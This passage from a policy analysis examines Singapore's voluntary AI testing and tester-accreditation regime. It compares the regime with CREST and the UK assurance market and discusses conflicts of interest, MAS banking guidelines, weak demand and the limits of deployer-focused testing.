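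Applicants must hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems) or apply for it at the same time, but they do not have to be CREST members. The accreditation requirement makes the scheme narrower than Singapore's, because a specialist in hallucination or hiring bias with no penetration-testing business would not qualify. CREST also has a separate accreditation for firms that use AI in their own penetration tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* named ten firms in September 2026 that hold this separate accreditation.

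### Where the state makes a difference

| Question | Singapore's programme | The UK market | CREST's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates demand? | Deployers, with encouragement and introductions from IMDA and the Foundation | Investors, insurers and corporate buyers | Clients who want proof of AI security skills |
| Who sets the yardstick? | IMDA, after consulting industry | No single body | CREST |
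| Who pays the tester? | The deployer, possibly with state help in the Sandbox | The client | The client |
| Who sees the results? | The deployer and the tester, unless they share them | The client and the tester, unless they share them | The client and the tester, unless they share them |
| Who can punish bad work? | Clients, by leaving or suing; the Foundation, by refusing renewal | Clients, by leaving or suing | Clients, by leaving or suing; CREST, through its control of accreditation |

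The Singapore state has changed the answers to the first two questions most. In Britain, demand comes from businesses with money at stake. techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade association with an interest in a growing market, but these businesses have their own reasons to care whether a test is good. For example, an insurer that relies on a careless test may have to pay a claim.

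Rather than wait for such buyers, IMDA and the Foundation recruited deployers for the pilot and introduced many of them to testers. The Foundation now offers accredited firms introductions to potential customers. For a small testing firm, this may be worth more than the free application, because a young company with good engineers can still fail if no bank will be its first client. But testers could come to depend on official introductions, and if companies take part because a government agency asked them to, demand may fade when the agency turns to something else.

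A shared definition of a good test also helps buyers, who would otherwise have to compare several firms' private definitions. IMDA is also trying to spread its methods abroad. In April 2026 Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmark testing and red teaming of generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) traces the proposal to AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Sandbox. If other countries' standards bodies adopt it, they will share control of its contents, and an accreditor elsewhere could use the same standard. For now, the guidance the Foundation names is IMDA's.

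The client's position is much the same in all three columns. It chooses the tester, pays most or all of the bill and can usually keep a bad result private. Accreditation makes an incompetent test less likely, but the client can still shop for an easy one. Suppose a recruitment company wants to show that its hiring model is trustworthy. One accredited firm proposes to compare how often the model rejects qualified men and qualified women. Another proposes a general content-safety test, which the model will almost certainly pass. Both firms could do their tests competently and within scope, so the recruiter can hire the second and advertise that an accredited tester has examined its product.

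### One owner, many roles

IMDA writes the testing guidance. Its subsidiary, the Foundation, brings companies together, accredits testers, introduces them to customers and promotes AI testing. Singapore divides similar work differently for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. ISO and the IEC publish the standard, and certification bodies audit companies against it. The Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, checks the certification bodies. It opened its programme for them in February 2025, according to its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025).

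The division might matter if an accredited firm passed a medical chatbot that later gave patients dangerous dosing advice. An investigation might find that the firm was careless, that the Foundation should not have accredited it, or that IMDA's guidance was too weak. The Foundation would have a stake in all three findings, while also trying to persuade other hospitals that outside testing is worth buying.

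In the Foundation's defence, its reputation depends on the quality of its list, which would lose its value if accredited firms repeatedly did bad work. It also charges no fees, so unlike an accreditor that relies on them, it loses no income when it turns an applicant away. CREST combines roles too, since it sets the standard, assesses firms against it and has testing firms as members. With so few qualified people in the field, some overlap between those who write the rules and those who follow them is probably unavoidable for now.

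The role of AI developers is a separate concern. Google and Microsoft sell models and agents that accredited firms may test, and both were original premier members. Chee reported that they were also among the companies IMDA consulted on its Starter Kit for agents. It makes sense to include them because their engineers know a great deal about how these systems fail, but they also benefit if guidance puts most of the burden on the companies that use their models. Singapore's programmes do concentrate on finished applications, but there are sound technical reasons for this, so it is weak evidence that the developers have influenced the rules in their favour.

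Another premier member, Aicadium, committed to developing algorithmic audits and "third party AI test lab capabilities", according to IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, a collection of statements from the 2023 launch. Aicadium was not among the first five accredited firms, but if it or another premier member applied, the Foundation would have to assess a company that helps guide its strategy.

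A published conflict-of-interest rule would deal with much of this. The programme page had none in late August 2026, six weeks before the launch, and the AI Verify Foundation's summary of its October launch announcement does not mention one. The pilot barred organisations from testing their own applications, but the accreditation criteria do not. Nor do they prevent a firm from testing a system on which it has also advised the client. A firm's own professional rules might forbid this, but a buyer would have to ask the firm.

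The programme page also did not cover complaints or the withdrawal of an accreditation before its 12 months are up. The Foundation may have covered both in its agreements with the firms, but a dissatisfied client would not know from the page where to complain, and other buyers would not know whether anyone had. The Singapore Accreditation Council, by contrast, publishes changes in the status of the organisations it accredits, including voluntary withdrawals. Its *CAB Status Update* page lists the company's name, the scope affected and the date. The Foundation has promised to keep refining its programme, and it could adopt the same practice before the first five accreditations expire in October 2027.

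## What observers make of a voluntary system

A company in Singapore can deploy most AI applications without running AI Verify, hiring an outside tester or publishing any results. A testing firm can sell its services without accreditation. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024), lawyers at Allen & Gledhill, described the country's rules for evaluating AI as "entirely advisory and non-binding" in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*. That description still fits AI Verify and the Starter Kits. But companies that use AI have other legal duties, and much of the argument about the voluntary system is over how far those duties make up for the lack of mandatory testing.

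### What the law already covers

The Singapore chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, by the law firm Drew & Napier, lists the voluntary frameworks alongside laws that apply to particular uses of AI.

| Use of AI | Binding rule | Still voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Employers must follow fair-employment rules, whatever tools they use | Using AI Verify to compare error rates between groups |
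| Processing personal data | The Personal Data Protection Act applies to private companies | Using IMDA's tests for data leakage |
| Running a medical device that relies on machine learning | The device needs registration before use | Hiring an accredited AI tester |
| Making abusive fake images of a person | The victim can sue under a 2025 online safety act | Red teaming an image generator to see whether it produces them |

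Most of these rules concern harm rather than testing. An employer that used the hypothetical hiring model, with its 15-point gap between two groups, could not blame the software for discrimination. But Chambers lists no duty to calculate the gap before using the model.

People harmed by AI can also go to court. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) note in *Governing intelligence* that Singapore has no product liability laws, so a claimant would rely on contract, tort or statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act. In the enforcement that Chambers describes, courts have reprimanded lawyers and litigants for using AI output without checking it, and have made some of them pay costs.

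### New expectations for banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, is moving closer to requiring tests. It consulted on guidelines for AI risk management in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026), MAS expects institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and cover AI from outside suppliers. How much an institution has to do depends on the risk.

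The expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027. Those on life-cycle controls and capability follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. Testing probably belongs to the later stage, because Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists it among the life-cycle controls in the consultation draft. By October 2028, a bank should therefore be ready to show MAS how it tests its AI.

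These supervisory expectations are not a statute, but a bank has good reason to satisfy the authority that licenses it. None of the key expectations calls for using AI Verify or hiring an outside tester, so a bank with capable engineers could presumably do the work itself.

The expectation about suppliers may help the testing market more. Institutions are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when another company developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot may therefore want evidence beyond the vendor's own claims.

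### Soft standards with the law behind them

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, presents voluntary testing as an early stage. Andrews reports in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that she said in July 2025 she hoped companies would help create "soft" standards, which could later become the basis of formal ones. Formal standards can also be voluntary, as the international testing standard that Singapore proposed in April 2026 would be unless a government or a customer insisted on it.

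Lim How Khang, in *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026), argues that assurance can partly substitute for a general AI law because other laws back it up. Lim, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, points to a record of enforcement, such as the S$27.45 million in penalties that MAS imposed on nine financial institutions in July 2025. He also points to Parliament's speed in passing a ban on realistic fakes of candidates in online election advertising, which took about five weeks in late 2024.

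Singapore's regulators have shown that they are willing to act, but Lim cites no penalty for failing to test an AI system. Fast legislation also depends on somebody noticing the harm. Lim acknowledges that the system moves fastest on harms that citizens can easily see, such as scams and election deepfakes. Harm from the hiring model would be harder to spot, because each applicant sees only one rejection and the gap between the groups appears only when someone compares many decisions. If the employer makes that comparison and keeps the result private, Parliament won't know there is a harm to legislate against.

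Lim also expects procurement, insurance and companies' checks on their suppliers to turn voluntary guidance into something close to a requirement. A public hospital might, for instance, accept bids only from chatbot vendors that had followed the Starter Kit. He says that in some procurement settings firms must already show how they have assessed, tested and governed their AI, but he does not name a public buyer that requires this. Japan is a clearer case. Its 2026 guideline for government purchases of generative AI sets testing requirements for suppliers and has them checked again after a major model update, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

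Singapore's financial sector shows that voluntary principles can be slow to turn into firmer expectations. MAS published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. Its new guidelines came eight years later and will not fully apply until 2028.

Allen and colleagues likewise stress the government's willingness and capacity to intervene, which they connect to Singapore's small size, its preference for consensus and the long dominance of one party. They see Singapore's influence in the AI guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published in 2024, but they leave open whether the approach would work in a country with a different size and regulatory culture. Their caution seems right, because a government can copy a checklist far more easily than the ability to pass a law in five weeks. Where the legislature is often deadlocked, companies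 have less reason to fear that ignoring voluntary rules will lead to binding ones.

### Weak demand

A voluntary test is of little use if few companies take it. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together industry, academia and civil society, co-hosted a workshop on assurance in Glasgow, where 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the field's biggest gaps. The organisers also asked which policies would raise demand. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 46% of the 76 respondents chose legislation, the most popular answer, and 41% chose transparency measures, such as registers of AI uses and incident reporting.

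That is about 35 people against 31, at an event for people who work on assurance. Some of them would presumably gain from a law that sent them clients. The poll is therefore weak evidence about which policy would work, and it was not about Singapore.

Partnership on AI gives a more useful explanation for the low demand. Companies lack clear expectations from regulators, know little about what outside testing offers or about the risks of newer systems, and worry about exposing their technology. Singapore's programmes address most of these problems with introductions, guidance and confidentiality, but outside a few sectors, regulators still haven't told companies that they expect tests.

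Testers at the workshop also reported that clients seldom ask for monitoring after release. If Singapore's deployers behave the same way, they will pay for one test before launch and miss faults that appear later. IMDA's Starter Kit for agents recommends continued monitoring and retesting, but this advice is also voluntary.

### Misuse and serious risks

In *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), Manoj Harjani questions whether existing law and voluntary guidance are enough for serious risks to safety and security. He thinks discussions of AI governance have focused on accidental harm, such as bias, and given too little attention to people who misuse or manipulate AI on purpose. For example, an attacker might fool a face recognition system that controls entry to a building.

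Singapore partly addresses this by giving companies plenty of resources to protect their own chatbots. Some of the pilot's testers used red teaming, and the Starter Kit for language-model applications covers hostile prompts. In 2024, the national cybersecurity agency published guidelines on securing AI systems. Schwab and colleagues count AI Verify among the very few government-produced toolkits that name specific technical attacks.

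None of this stops a person who wants to use AI to do harm. A criminal who runs a freely available model to write scam messages will not test it for undesirable content first, even if testing were compulsory. A government needs criminal law, policing and cybersecurity to deal with this kind of misuse. In 2025, for instance, Singapore amended its Penal Code to make it easier to act against AI-generated child abuse material.

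Harjani also doubted that Singapore could stay "pretty relaxed" about regulation, as a television journalist had described it. In October 2026 Teo said that the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as AI systems become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). Her statement fits his prediction, though the safeguards could be anything from more guidance to a new law.

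### Failures in the underlying model

Lim concedes that a system built around deployers misses some risks. A local regulator can supervise a bank or clinic in Singapore that uses AI. But if a model fails at a more basic level, or someone abroad uses one to launch a cyberattack, there may be no Singapore deployer to hold responsible. He leaves such risks to security agencies or future legislation.

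Outside the EU, AI Verify was the only framework in Schwab and colleagues' sample with a provision on assessing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks before release. But a retailer that adds a chatbot to its website is poorly placed to find out whether the model behind it could help someone build a weapon, and the model's developer is much better placed to do so.

In Lim's view, a small, open economy cannot change how foreign companies build frontier models, the most advanced kind, through its own laws alone. Most of the places that Schwab and colleagues studied have not tried. Only the EU and South Korea had binding evaluation duties that reached the companies building general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU.)

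In Illinois, by contrast, a law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The leading developers are not based in Illinois either, but many are elsewhere in the United States, so the law should be easier to enforce than a similar one in Singapore would be.

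Illinois audits developers, while Singapore tests applications, and neither approach can replace the other. A Singapore hospital could not learn from an audit of a developer whether its own chatbot looks up the right drug dose, and testing that chatbot would reveal little about whether the developer had adequate safeguards against its model helping with a cyberattack.

### Recognition abroad

Lim also admits that assurance is "worth little if no one else honours it". A Singapore company that had paid for a test of its customer-service chatbot would have to pay for three more to sell it in three neighbouring countries if each required its own test.

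Singapore has linked its framework to documents that foreign companies already use, including those of NIST and ISO. Derek Ho, a privacy officer at Mastercard, told Andrews that this approach lets a business apply one set of controls in several countries. It saves paperwork, but it doesn't oblige foreign regulators to accept a Singapore test.

Lim reports that work with the United States on mutual recognition has begun. He sees ASEAN's Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which governments planned to sign in late 2026, as an early indicator for Southeast Asia. The agreement is mostly about digital trade, and he expects it to help only if the final text also covers AI testing.

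### Capacity first, obligation later

Schwab and colleagues compared rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification were in binding law. Ninety of the 136 involved self-assessment, and thirty allowed for an independent third party.

Singapore's reliance on voluntary rules is therefore common, and its use of outside testers goes further than most. But Schwab and colleagues group Singapore with India as a clear case of a government that publishes testing methods without obliging anyone to apply them. They write of Singapore's guidance that "none of it binds". The only firm commitment they found was the government's own pledge, in its 2023 national strategy, to test frontier models.

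They also list Singapore among several governments whose approach is "capacity first, obligation deferred". Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI proposed a baseline of required safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers. The accreditation now exists, and the Starter Kits provide a baseline of tests, but companies don't have to run them.

This comparison is a limited assessment of Singapore. The researchers left out most laws that apply to AI only in general terms, so their count misses much of the legal backing that Lim describes. They also stopped collecting material on 30 July 2026, before MAS issued its guidelines. And they studied what the documents require, not what companies do. An expert from Japan told them that Japanese companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". If companies in Singapore treat IMDA's guidance the same way, the system is less voluntary than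 it looks, but the study has no comparable interview from Singapore.

There is a reasonable case for deferring a general duty to test, since companies could meet it by choosing an easy test. Schwab and colleagues found that most instruments in their sample name a kind of test without defining what counts as failure, and Singapore has no agreed pass marks either.

Keeping the results private is harder to defend on those grounds, because disclosure does not require a pass mark. The government could require a lender to publish which tests it ran on its credit model and the error rates it found, even if nobody had agreed on an acceptable rate. Applicants, journalists and regulators could then compare lenders. Some companies would object that this exposed trade secrets or helped attackers, so the rule would need exceptions. If it covered only companies that joined the voluntary programmes, it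 would also make joining less attractive. A rule for all high-risk applications of a given kind would avoid that problem.

### Evidence of use and effect

It is hard to tell how many companies use AI Verify, because they can run the software on their own machines without telling anyone. The Foundation's membership is a poor guide, because a company can join without testing anything. So is the number of applications in the pilot and the Sandbox, because they were not necessarily tested with AI Verify. Lai and colleagues name a few of the toolkit's first adopters but do not give a total or say how often these companies used it.

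Evidence that the system has an effect comes mainly from participants. Mohammed Rahim, a data chief at Standard Chartered, told Andrews that the 2025 pilot had let the bank compare its approach to evaluation with that of outsiders. That autumn, the bank was still piloting the application while incorporating what it had learned. This suggests that the exercise influenced the bank's preparations for release, but it does not show that the application became safer. A bank that volunteered for the pilot may also have already been more careful than most.

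An independent evaluator could learn more by comparing the number of serious faults that emerge after release in similar applications with and without an outside test. That would require access to records that deployers now keep private. As a smaller step, the Foundation could ask each Sandbox participant, six months after its test, how many faults the tester found and how many the company has fixed, then publish the totals without naming anyone.
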